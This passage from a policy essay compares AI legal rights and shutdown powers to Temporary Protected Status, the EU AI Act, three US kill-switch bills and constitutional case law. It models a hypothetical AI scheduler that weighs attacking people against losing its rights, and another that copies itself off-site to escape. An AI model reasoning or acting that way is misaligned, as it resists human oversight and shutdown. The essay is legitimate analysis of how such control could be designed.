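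Temporary Protected Status (TPS) is granted for at most 18 months at a time, according to *Sanitized and Unreviewable* (Guttentag, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security must then review conditions in the country concerned and end its designation if they no longer meet the statutory tests. If the Secretary makes no decision, the status continues for another six months. Under an ordinary sunset clause, the same inaction would end the holders' rights.

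Many designations lasted for decades. Somalia's began in 1991 and was still in force in June 2026, and Salvadorans have had the status since two earthquakes in 2001. Others ended quickly, including Rwanda's after three years and Guinea's after less than three, and nobody challenged those decisions in court.

In 2025 the Trump administration set out to limit the programme, and by June 2026 it had ended all 13 designations that had come up for renewal. People from the affected countries sued, and lower courts blocked several terminations. But the Supreme Court twice let the government end Venezuela's designation while the litigation continued.

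On 25 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in *Mullin v. Doe* (2026), a case about Syria and Haiti. The majority held that the TPS statute bars judges from hearing any challenge to a termination except a constitutional one. The Haitian plaintiffs had raised a constitutional claim, arguing that the government ended their status because of race. The Court thought this claim would probably fail, partly because the plaintiffs had themselves offered another explanation, that the administration opposed the programme as earlier governments had run it. When the Court ruled, the State Department was still giving Americans its strongest warnings against travelling to either country, as KBIA's *Trump can begin deportations of Syrian, Haitian TPS holders, Supreme Court says* (2026) reports.

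The Secretary must still apply the statutory tests, but nobody with TPS can ask a judge whether the Secretary applied them correctly. If a legislature copied this arrangement for AI, the scheduler's rights would nominally depend on conditions, but in practice one official could revoke them at will, however well the scheduler behaved.

The terminations also undermine the calculation about rolling renewal, which assumes that each vote is independent and has the same odds. A system that relied on two decades of Salvadoran renewals would have estimated its chance of renewal at close to 100 percent. After one change of government, every designation that came up for decision over the next year and a half ended. Renewals depend heavily on who is in office, so a long run of them is weak evidence of what will happen after the next election.

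Four countries' designations were still in place after the ruling, and the automatic extension has since protected people from all four without giving them much security. About 11,000 Lebanese received another six months in May 2026 because the government had made no decision, according to AP's *Temporary protections for about 200,000 Salvadoran immigrants are in limbo*. El Salvador's date passed in September, also without a decision. In October the government told Ukrainians and Sudanese that they too could keep their status, and that it would announce decisions "at the appropriate time", according to KSL's *US says immigrants from Ukraine, Sudan can keep protected status for now*. On 2 December, PBS News' *How a cryptic message from the Trump administration* (2026) reported that the government had neither extended nor ended the status of more than 270,000 people.

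A termination takes effect 60 days after the government publishes it or when the latest extension runs out, whichever is later. Just after a full extension, an AI in the same position could count on about 18 months of trade, worth roughly 1,640 at one deal a day. Near the end of a term, it could count on only 60 days, worth 180. Both amounts are far below the 5,000 it could gain by attacking.

### What happens to people who relied on renewal?

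Daysi Gonzalez was six and visiting California with her family when the first of the 2001 earthquakes struck El Salvador. Now 31, she is a partner in the consulting firm where she started as an intern and owns a home with her sister, according to NPR's *Trump administration allows TPS to continue for Salvadorans* (2026). She may have to give up all of this if the government ends Temporary Protected Status (TPS) for Salvadorans. TPS offers no route to citizenship, and she told NPR that she had found few other legal ways to stay.

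Every renewal made it more reasonable for people like her to build lives in the United States, and so made the eventual loss larger. But the statutory tests cover only conditions in the home country and, in some cases, the American national interest, not how long people have lived in the United States or what they have built there. Reliance gave people with TPS a strong political argument and a reason to sue, but no legal right to another renewal.

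It may still have made the status harder to end. Nobody sued when the short designations for Rwanda and Guinea ended, while the terminations since 2025 have led to lawsuits across the country. The comparison is rough, because the recent terminations also affected far more people and came from an administration openly hostile to the programme.

An expiry date on AI rights would probably become harder to enforce in a similar way. After ten years, the ports, their insurers and the shipping lines would depend on the scheduler's contracts, and they would lobby for renewal whether or not the scheduler was safe. The date would be easiest to enforce in the first few years, before anyone relied on the rights, but people would also know least about the system then.

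### Could the AI keep what it had earned?

The National Salvadoran American Association is asking Congress to extend Temporary Protected Status by another 18 months to give people time to sell their homes and businesses. A law on AI rights could go further and protect whatever a system had acquired before its rights expired. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights are mostly useless if a government can seize the proceeds. An AI scheduler that expected to lose its savings when its rights expired would have a strong reason to spend them on preventing that loss.

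Protecting an AI's savings deters it from attacking only if an attack would put them at risk. If the scheduler were certain to win, it would keep its savings anyway, so legal protection would not affect its choice. Suppose it has saved 7,500, its rights expire tomorrow, and an off-switch would stop an attack 40 percent of the time. If it accepts expiry, it keeps the 7,500. If it attacks, it has a 60 percent chance of 12,500 and a 40 percent chance of nothing, which is also worth 7,500 on average. With anything more in savings, the scheduler does better by letting its rights expire. If people were going to confiscate the money, accepting expiry would be worth nothing and the scheduler would attack.

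At 3 per round, saving 7,500 takes 2,500 rounds, or nearly seven years of daily deals with no spending. The remedy therefore works for old, rich systems but does little to restrain new ones. It also relies on the off-switch, since the scheduler would need savings of 45,000 if the switch stopped only 10 percent of attacks.

Savings are no use to a system that its owner may delete, so the protection against deletion would have to outlast the expiry date as well. That protection would also help prevent conflict. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an obedient AI with only basic protections gets a payoff of 1,500. If the scheduler expected that much after expiry, it would prefer trade until fewer than 1,167 rounds remained, compared with 1,667 if it expected nothing. At one deal a day, this shortens the dangerous period before expiry from about four years and seven months to three years and two months.

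A system that had become property again could not own anything, so somebody else, such as an independent trustee, would have to hold the money. The trustee could pay for storage and perhaps for a restart if lawmakers later revived the rights. The expiry date would then end only the scheduler's power to make new contracts and acquire more property. Critics who want rights to disappear completely would find this too weak, but a deadlock in the legislature could no longer destroy a system by accident.

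The scheduler would also have to believe that lawmakers who had let its contract rights lapse would leave the trust alone. If an ordinary statute created the trust, the same legislature could abolish it a week later.

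## How can a power to shut down AI be written into law?

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123, that covered both legal personality for AI and off-switches but did not connect them. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good any damage they caused. In an annex, a model licence advised designers to build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)". The Parliament wanted electronic personality mainly to compensate victims, and nothing in the resolution gave an electronic person a right not to be switched off.

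The Commission never proposed electronic personality. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, arguing among other things that a robot modelled on a natural person would acquire human rights. In October 2020 the Parliament abandoned the idea in a second resolution, which described AI systems as having no legal personality. The EU has since extended manufacturers' liability instead, through a product liability directive that covers software. Member states had to apply the directive by 9 December 2026.

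The European Parliament's advice that designers include a kill switch was voluntary, but a similar requirement became law in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024.

### A stop button in European law

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. For example, a port scheduling program that froze with containers hanging in the air would not meet that requirement.

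The person at the controls may press the stop button for any reason, even if nobody has found the system dangerous. The stop can last indefinitely, and nobody reviews it. Article 79 lets national authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, normally within 15 working days. The company has a right to be heard and can use any appeals that national law provides.

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but the EU has postponed Article 14 until at least December 2027. Even then, it might not apply to the port scheduler, because the Act's list of high-risk infrastructure includes road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not ports.

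### Three American bills

The United States had three relevant bills in Congress in December 2026, and none had become law.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu as their caucus chair, and he wanted the bill passed before the Congress ended.

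Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the same day. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text by the end of the month.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar followed in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* described it as still in committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* said it was unlikely to pass. Any of the three bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

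| | Who may order a shutdown | On what finding | Against whom | For how long | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that cost over $100 million in computing to develop | No limit | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
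| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | Hearing in the department; federal court after a final order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The system is potentially dangerous, as Tom's Guide describes it | Developers and distributors of advanced AI | Not given in the sponsors' summary | Not given in the sponsors' summary |

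#### What counts as danger

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, covered incidents would include sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer did not intend, would also count, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, that category would cover a chatbot that had learned to flatter its users to keep them talking, although the Secretary's response would have to be proportionate. The Secretary would also update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and could expand the power by changing them.

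The FRONTIER Act has a much higher threshold. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary would have to foresee a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The incident would also have to be of a listed kind, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and the risk would have to be present or impending. However, the Secretary could act before an incident happened, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act requires that one has already happened.

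Neither bill clearly fits the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast notes that covered incidents must occur outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, but the Secretary would have had to find that the agents might soon kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

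#### How long a mistake could last

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce made a provisional order against the port scheduler's developer on 1 March, judging the risk too urgent for advance notice. The developer would have ten days to apply for a hearing, and the department would have another 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", an undemanding standard. The order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary had made a full written finding and issued a final order.

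Until then no court could intervene, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified it, but the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order could last for years through renewals, each requiring a new finding. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them.

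The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker protections against error. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The appeals court could review the order, but the bill sets no standard for that review. The bill also wouldn't require the Secretary to re-examine the order later.

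Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency. He offers no evidence for the comparison, but the Act's definition of loss of control is open to misuse, and its procedure looks slow. A company would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing any order. The FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for a report, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

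Thierer also predicts that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. That could happen under almost any safety rule, and it is as much a reason to set a demanding minimum as to set none.

#### Suspension or deletion?

A company that received an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the technical record of the model's activity. The drafters presumably wanted to keep evidence for investigators, but the effect is close to the suspension that Alexander and Simon propose. The requirement falls short of their proposal because the company would not have to save the system's state or keep the weights for a set period.

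The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model under the FRONTIER Act but could not order its destruction. The bill's emergency section would not stop the developer from deleting a suspended model. A suspension or restriction would cover retrained versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by releasing an update.

Only the superintelligence bill provides for destroying AI systems. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order systems disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated before the bill's release, adds that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence. The summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human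 cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks; the Los Angeles Times account of the later bill has only "exceeds". Under either definition, the abilities that would make a system subject to destruction might also one day help support its claim to be a person.

#### Powers over companies

All these laws impose duties on companies and people, and were written on the assumption that AI has no rights. Under both July bills, only the company could challenge an order. If the company agreed with the Secretary, or wanted to close an unprofitable product anyway, nobody could object on the system's behalf. These texts are therefore useful models for the mechanics of shutdown, but none was written to limit a right held by the system itself.

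### What if a later law gave AI systems rights?

Suppose Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act in 2027, and in 2040 passed a second law forbidding anyone to stop a recognised AI person without a court order. (As a federal law, the 2040 law would override the state bans on AI personhood.) A month later, the Secretary orders the port scheduler's developer to switch the scheduler off at once. The developer would break the 2040 law by obeying, but would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day if it refused.

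When two statutes conflict, the later one normally prevails. If it doesn't mention the earlier one, lawyers call this implied repeal. American courts are reluctant to find an implied repeal, so they usually look for a reading that leaves both laws in effect. They accept an implied repeal only if the two laws can't be reconciled or the later one clearly replaces all of the earlier one.

*Morton v. Mancari* (1974) suggests that a specific power to shut down AI systems could survive a later law giving them general rights. A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in most federal employment, and employees who were not Native American argued that the ban had ended the preference. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a later general law does not normally override an earlier specific one.

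The government's lawyer would argue that the shutdown power is the more specific law, because it covers only a few large systems and only after an incident. The scheduler's lawyer would answer that the 2040 law is more specific, because it covers only AI persons and sets out exactly how someone may stop one. Both descriptions are accurate. The rule works well when one law's subject falls entirely inside the other's, as the Bureau's jobs fell inside federal employment, but here the two laws' subjects only overlap.

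The Endangered Species Act shows the risk of a strict protective law that has no suitable exception. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam because it would have wiped out the snail darter, a small fish. Congress had kept funding the dam after passing the Act, but the Court refused to treat the funding as an implied exception. Congress exempted the dam by name in 1979, more than a year after the ruling. A program that is copying itself to other computers would have to be stopped much sooner.

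#### Priority clauses

A drafter can reduce the uncertainty by stating which law prevails. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make the bill's emergency section the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly referred to that section.

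Even without AI rights, this clause could interfere with another bill's shutdown power. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on the same day, does not mention the clause. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a developer could claim that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable, and the government would have to reply that the order responded to a past incident, not an imminent risk.

The clause also would not protect the shutdown power against a later AI rights law, because it limits other powers to restrict AI, not laws that protect AI. A drafter would need a different sentence to do that, such as one providing that no other law limits the power unless that law names the relevant section.

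A rights law can have a priority clause too. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which protects religious practice against federal interference, applies to every later federal statute that does not expressly exclude it. If an AI rights law and a shutdown law both had such a clause, each would be written to prevail unless the other expressly excluded it. The argument for the later law would be stronger, because one Congress cannot bind the next. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court confirmed that a later Congress may depart from such clauses by implication as well as expressly. A priority clause is therefore strong evidence of what lawmakers wanted, but it cannot guarantee that their law will prevail.

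Europe is simpler in one respect, because EU law prevails over conflicting national law. If France alone gave AI systems a right not to be stopped, a French company could not rely on that right to avoid fitting the stop button. A later EU regulation on AI rights would raise the same questions as in the United States. Priority clauses do not work against a constitutional right, which overrides ordinary statutes.

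The safest course would be to write the shutdown exception into the law that grants the right, and have the separate provision that creates the shutdown power refer to it. Courts would then interpret the two as one scheme, and lawmakers would have to think about shutdown when they granted the right.

### An illustrative exception

The text below is an illustration, and no legislature has considered it. It would belong in a statute that gave AI persons the rights to keep running and not to be deleted. An "operator" is whoever runs the system or the computers it runs on.

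> 1. *Suspension.* The operator or the regulator may suspend an AI person if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the AI person is likely to cause death, serious injury or serious damage to an essential service, or to escape human control, and that no milder measure would prevent this in time. Saving money is not a ground.
> 2. *Urgent action.* The operator may act under clause 1 without prior approval. Within 24 hours it must send its reasons and the relevant logs to the regulator and to the AI person's representative.
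> 3. *Preservation.* The operator must preserve the AI person's weights and state at its own expense until a restart or a court order for deletion.
> 4. *Review.* An independent tribunal must decide within 14 days whether to continue the suspension. It may extend the suspension by up to 90 days at a time if whoever wants the extension provides clear and convincing evidence of present danger. If the tribunal misses a deadline, the suspension continues for 30 days and then ends.
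> 5. *Deletion.* Only a court may order deletion, and only if it is proved beyond reasonable doubt that the AI person would remain dangerous in secure storage. Anyone may destroy an AI person if nothing else would save a human life in immediate danger.
> 6. *Wrongful suspension.* An operator that suspended an AI person without reasonable grounds must restart it, compensate it and give up any profit from the suspension.
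> 7. *Priority.* This section prevails over any other Act that protects AI systems, unless a later Act names this section.

The standard of proof rises with the harm to the AI person. An engineer acting in the middle of the night needs only reasonable grounds. A long suspension requires roughly the standard American courts apply when committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, and deletion requires the standard used in criminal trials.

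The rule for a missed deadline is a compromise between two approaches. If the Secretary does not act, an order stays in force under the AI Kill Switch Act but ends under the FRONTIER Act. The first approach gives officials no reason to decide, while the second could release a dangerous system because a tribunal was short of staff. Keeping the order in force for thirty extra days would give the regulator time to ask a court to make the tribunal act. A legislature unwilling to risk any automatic restart could remove the automatic expiry, but this would make indefinite suspension easier.

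#### An urgent threat

At two in the morning the port scheduler starts copying itself to a computer outside the port. The engineer on duty suspends it five minutes later. The attempt gives her reasonable grounds to think it may escape, and she doesn't need to call the regulator first. She saves its weights and state, and sends the logs to the scheduler's lawyer that afternoon.

The lawyer might argue that cutting the outside connection would have been enough. The engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe otherwise, so she wins if she had reason to suspect another way out. If the logs later show that a contractor had ordered a routine backup, the tribunal restarts the scheduler within two weeks, and the operator owes nothing because the engineer's belief was reasonable when she acted.

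If the copying had finished before she noticed, the company that owned the outside computer would meet the definition of an operator, so it could suspend the copy. The regulator could too. Somebody would have to find the copy before either could act.

The draft works less well against a slower threat. Suppose the scheduler has done nothing suspicious but fails a safety test. In the earlier example, a system that failed the test had only a 15 percent chance of being dangerous, yet suspending all the systems that failed could easily be worthwhile. A 15 percent chance does not make harm "likely", so clause 1 would not permit suspension. A drafter who wanted to allow suspension while engineers ran a second test could replace "is likely to" with "poses a serious risk that it will". That wording would also make it easier for an operator with other motives to justify a suspension.

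#### A shutdown to save money

Now suppose the scheduler is harmless, but its operator has found a newer program that would save $3 million a year. The operator could not openly use the exception, because saving money is not one of its grounds. The operator would have to keep the scheduler running or offer it something in return for agreeing to stop. Under the European law and the three American bills, the operator could delete the scheduler because it would be the operator's property.

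A less honest operator might find an old backup on an outside server, call it an attempted escape, and use that as a pretext to suspend the scheduler under clause 2. Two weeks later, the tribunal orders a restart after the scheduler's lawyer shows that the engineers had known about the backup for a year and that the operator had signed the contract for the new program a month before raising the alarm.

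The operator has saved about $115,000 in those two weeks and must give it up under clause 6, but that may not be enough to stop it from lying. If it thought it had an even chance of deceiving the tribunal and winning a 90-day extension, success would bring its total savings to about $855,000. Leaving aside any compensation it would owe the scheduler, the fine for being caught would have to exceed $855,000 to deter it. But if honest mistakes drew the same fine, the engineer at two in the morning might hesitate while the scheduler escaped. The fine should therefore apply only to an operator that knew its story was false.

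The case is harder when the operator wants the cheaper program and the scheduler really did try to escape. Clause 1 depends on the danger, not the operator's motive, so the suspension stands, which is right for public safety. But clause 3 makes the operator pay only for storage, so once the operator had its replacement, it could leave the scheduler unrepaired for decades at little cost.

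## Would safety exceptions survive if AI rights entered a constitution?

If a statute's safety exception proved faulty, for example because it let operators leave suspended systems unrepaired for decades, the legislature could amend it the following year. A constitution is much harder to amend. Suppose the United States adopted an amendment that barred anyone from stopping or destroying an AI person "except where necessary to protect human life". The exception would be as secure as the right, but a mistake in its wording, or in how judges read it, could last for generations.

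Courts might narrow a safety exception until shutdown became impractical. They could rule that a shutdown is "necessary" only after the operator has tried every milder measure and proved this at a hearing. An engineer with five minutes to stop a port-scheduling AI from copying itself could not meet those requirements in time, even though the exception would still be in the constitution.

Governments might instead widen the exception until the right protected nothing. A minister in a dispute with the port over fees could argue that the scheduler handles medical supplies, that any error might kill someone, and that he may therefore keep it off for as long as he likes. If judges accepted that argument, an AI person would have no grounds to sue.

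AI rights could also enter the US Constitution without an amendment. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments bar the federal government and the states from depriving any "person" of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and a court could decide that some AI system is a person. Companies gained protection this way in 1886, when the Supreme Court treated them as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment without hearing argument on whether they were. If judges did the same for an AI, they would have no written safety exception to apply and would have to build one from existing law on quarantine, psychiatric commitment and due process.

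No constitution protects AI systems, so the evidence here comes from analogies with American disputes about employees, citizens, prisoners, companies and abortion. These disputes were chosen because each tests whether a right or a limit on it lasts. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often such limits fail.

### What makes a rule hard to change?

Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, discuss two tests of entrenchment. One is whether a rule can survive when a present majority wants to change it, and the other is whether it is harder to change than it was to create. A federal constitutional amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by 38 of the 50 states. An amendment on AI rights would therefore pass the first test easily. It might fail the second, because changing it would require the same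 process as adopting it.

A court ruling on the amendment's meaning could pass both tests. Five Justices can narrow a safety exception in a single decision, but restoring it by amendment requires ratification by 38 states. One legislative chamber in each of 13 states could block ratification, and the 13 smallest states have less than 5 percent of the country's population. Americans have reversed Supreme Court rulings by amendment only a few times. They took about six months to reverse a 1970 ruling on the voting age, but 18 years to reverse the 1895 ruling against the federal income tax.

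Constitutional rules are less secure than they look, because a new court ruling is usually a quicker way to change them than an amendment. Levinson and Sachs observe that a constitutional right may be less entrenched than an ordinary statute if one Justice's vote could change it.

They also describe functional entrenchment, in which a rule is legally open to repeal but politically hard to remove. Congress could abolish Social Security, the American state pension, by an ordinary vote. Older Americans were not an especially powerful political group until the programme gave them benefits to defend and the means to organise, and politicians have been afraid to cut it since.

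Physical changes can entrench a rule too. Levinson and Sachs borrow the example of a legislature that wants to keep bicycles out of a park but cannot pass an unrepealable ban. It replaces the concrete paths with gravel, so a later legislature would have to pay for new paths before cyclists could return. A government could similarly protect the off-switch by requiring a physical cut-off in every large data centre. If a court later narrowed the legal exception, it could punish people for using the cut-offs, but the cut-offs would still work in an emergency.

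### Limits that courts removed

In 1972 a federal anti-poverty agency dismissed Wayne Kennedy, an employee in Chicago, for publicly accusing his regional director, without proof, of offering someone a $100,000 grant as a bribe. The director himself decided the case. The statute that protected federal employees from dismissal without good cause also let the agency refuse a hearing.

In *Arnett v. Kennedy* (1974), three Justices of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that Kennedy could not claim the right without the limit because Congress had put both in the same provision. He had to "take the bitter with the sweet". The other six Justices rejected that reasoning. Kennedy still lost, because two of the six thought a chance to reply before his dismissal and a full hearing afterwards were enough.

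The three Justices' view would suit anyone who wanted AI rights with a simple off-switch. A legislature could give the port scheduler a right to keep running and, in the same sentence, let the port's director alone decide whether it has become dangerous. The scheduler could not have the right without that condition.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this view in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). The Cleveland schools had dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, in 1980 because he wrote on his job application that he had no felony conviction, although he had been convicted of larceny in 1968. He later explained that he had thought the conviction was for a lesser offence, but nobody had asked him before dismissing him. The Court held that a legislature may decline to create a right to a job, but once it has created one, the Constitution determines what procedure officials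 must follow to take it away. Eight Justices agreed, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had taken the opposite view in *Arnett*. Only William Rehnquist, who wrote the *Arnett* opinion, dissented.

If courts counted the scheduler as a person and a public body ran the port, the same rule would apply to a right created by an ordinary statute. The director would have to explain the charge and the evidence and listen to a reply before ending the scheduler's rights, whatever procedure the statute set out.

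That would narrow the limit without making shutdown impractical. The first hearing required by *Loudermill* can be brief, because it only has to establish reasonable grounds for the charge. The Court added that an employer who sees a significant hazard can suspend the employee with pay. In 1997 it let a state university suspend a policeman without pay or a prior hearing after his arrest on a drug charge. In both cases the Court used the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, under which a serious danger would count in favour of suspending an AI first and hearing its objections afterwards.

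Suspension with pay might even improve the statutory exception for AI, under which an operator pays only for storage and so has no reason to hurry. In a separate opinion in *Loudermill*, Justice Thurgood Marshall pointed out that an employer who must keep paying an employee until the case ends will want a quick decision. Loudermill had waited about nine months for a ruling on his appeal.

The school board also argued that Loudermill had never had a right to the job, because it would not have hired him if he had told the truth. The Court refused to let the board recast its reason for firing him as a reason not to have hired him. That ruling helps with a weakness in Alexander and Simon's scheme, which is that a government lawyer might claim a dangerous AI had never really qualified as a person. It is only a partial answer, because the Court also relied on the board's failure to raise the argument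 earlier, and the government can still take citizenship from people who obtained it by fraud.

#### Citizenship

A 1940 law took citizenship away from Americans who voted in foreign elections. In *Perez v. Brownell* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress's power to regulate foreign affairs implied a power to pass such a law. Beys Afroyim, who was born in Poland and became an American in 1926, voted in an Israeli election in 1951. The State Department later refused to renew his passport.

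Afroyim lost in two lower courts, which followed *Perez*. But in *Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967), five Justices overruled *Perez* and held that Congress has no power, express or implied, to take away a person's citizenship unless that person voluntarily gives it up. William Brennan, who had voted for the government in *Perez* nine years earlier, was one of the five.

A different condition on citizenship survived in *Rogers v. Bellei* (1971). Aldo Bellei, born in Italy to an American mother, lost his citizenship because he had not lived in the United States for five years before he turned 28. The Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to people "born or naturalized in the United States", and five Justices thought the phrase did not cover him. His citizenship came from a statute, so Congress could attach a condition to it.

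*Loudermill* and *Bellei* together suggest that Congress could keep AI rights conditional by granting them only through statute. Congress would then have wide freedom to decide what a right covers and when it ends, although courts may require a fair procedure for deciding whether its condition has failed. If the right comes from the Constitution, Congress may be unable to attach any condition that the Constitution does not already allow. A later Court could reject a safety exception that judges had only inferred from the government's general duty to protect the public, just as a later Court rejected the implied power in *Perez*.

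### Limits that lasted

#### The punishment exception

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865 "except as a punishment for crime whereof the party shall have been duly convicted". The exception has not changed in more than 160 years, and prisoners who argue that the amendment protects them from compulsory work have generally lost.

The wording of the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for criminal punishment stayed the same, but states widened what it covered through their power to define crimes. After the Civil War, Southern states passed broad vagrancy laws, convicted large numbers of Black men under them, and hired the convicts out to plantations, mines and railways. Federal courts stopped some abuses. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. Alabama still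 leased convicts to private employers until 1928.

An exception for AI could grow in the same way if it relied on a term that the government defines. Suppose an amendment protected every AI person except one "duly found to be dangerous". A legislature could define a dangerous system as one that had ever declined an official's instruction. A court could check that officials had followed the definition but might be reluctant to rule the definition itself unreasonable.

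Many state constitutions had similar exceptions for punishment, and these have been easier to remove. Voters removed them in Colorado in 2018, Nebraska and Utah in 2020, Alabama, Oregon and Tennessee in 2022, and Nevada in 2024. Voters rejected a change in Louisiana in 2022 and in California in 2024. Most states bar prisoners from voting, so these campaigns depended on other people's votes.

Colorado's prison work programme continued after the constitutional text changed. In 2022 the state's Court of Appeals ruled against a prisoner who claimed that the 2018 vote had made the programme unlawful. If a safety exception were removed from a constitution, officials might similarly keep switching AI systems off until a court ordered them to stop.

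#### Reserved powers over companies

In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court stopped New Hampshire from taking control of a private college by rewriting its charter. The Court treated the charter as a contract, and the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts. In a separate opinion, Justice Joseph Story suggested that a state could avoid this limit by reserving the power to change a charter when it grants the charter.

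States soon routinely reserved the power to amend or repeal corporate charters in the charters themselves, general corporation laws and state constitutions. Delaware's corporation law still lets the legislature amend or repeal it whenever it chooses, and makes the law's provisions part of every Delaware company's charter.

A reserved power is probably the closest match for a revocable AI right, because the holder accepts the right knowing that the state can change it. The *Arnett* opinion relied on the same idea, quoting *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), in which the Court thought it would be "intolerable" for an association to accept a banking charter from Congress and then ask judges to remove its conditions. But the three Justices admitted that courts had ignored this principle as often as they followed it.

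The reserved power to repeal corporate charters has lasted for two centuries, but it gives a state less control than its wording suggests. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1881), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts repeal a street railway's charter but said the company's property still belonged to its shareholders. An AI has no shareholders, so a law that let the state revoke its legal status would need to specify what happens to its property.

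Companies have also gained constitutional rights that no state can remove by changing a charter. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence certain referendums. Rehnquist dissented there too, arguing that a state that creates a company need not give it political rights. Similarly, even if a legislature reserved the power to amend an AI's rights, judges could rule that the constitution protects the most important ones, which the legislature then could not remove.

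### A right that judges withdrew

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected a right to abortion since 1973. The Constitution does not mention abortion. The Justices in *Roe* had found the right in the Fourteenth Amendment's protection of "liberty". The majority in *Dobbs* held that an unwritten right must have deep roots in the country's history. Five Justices voted to overrule *Roe*, and three of them had joined the Court since 2017.

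In 2007, the legal scholar Ernest Young predicted that Congress was less likely to abolish Social Security over the next ten years than the country was to lose established constitutional rights, such as abortion. Levinson and Sachs later repeated his prediction. The Supreme Court didn't overturn *Roe* until 2022, after the ten years had passed, but Young was right that the constitutional right to abortion was less secure than Social Security.

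An AI right that judges read into the word "liberty" or "person" would be even easier to overturn than *Roe* was. No American legal tradition protects software from shutdown, so a Court applying the test from *Dobbs* would have little reason to keep the right. After only a few new appointments, the Court might reverse its recognition of AI persons and treat them as property again.

Contracts and property might be safer. The *Dobbs* majority gave little weight to the argument that people had organised their lives around access to abortion, but it accepted that courts can more easily weigh concrete reliance, as in property and contract cases. A shipping line that had signed a ten-year contract with the port scheduler could point to a definite loss if the Court withdrew the scheduler's rights. The scheduler's own interest in continuing to exist would be harder to present as concrete reliance.

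The political dispute over abortion continued after *Dobbs*. Voters in Michigan, Ohio and Arizona later wrote abortion rights into their state constitutions, which was possible because many people who wanted those rights could vote. AI persons without a vote would need human allies willing to vote for AI rights.

### What separates these cases?

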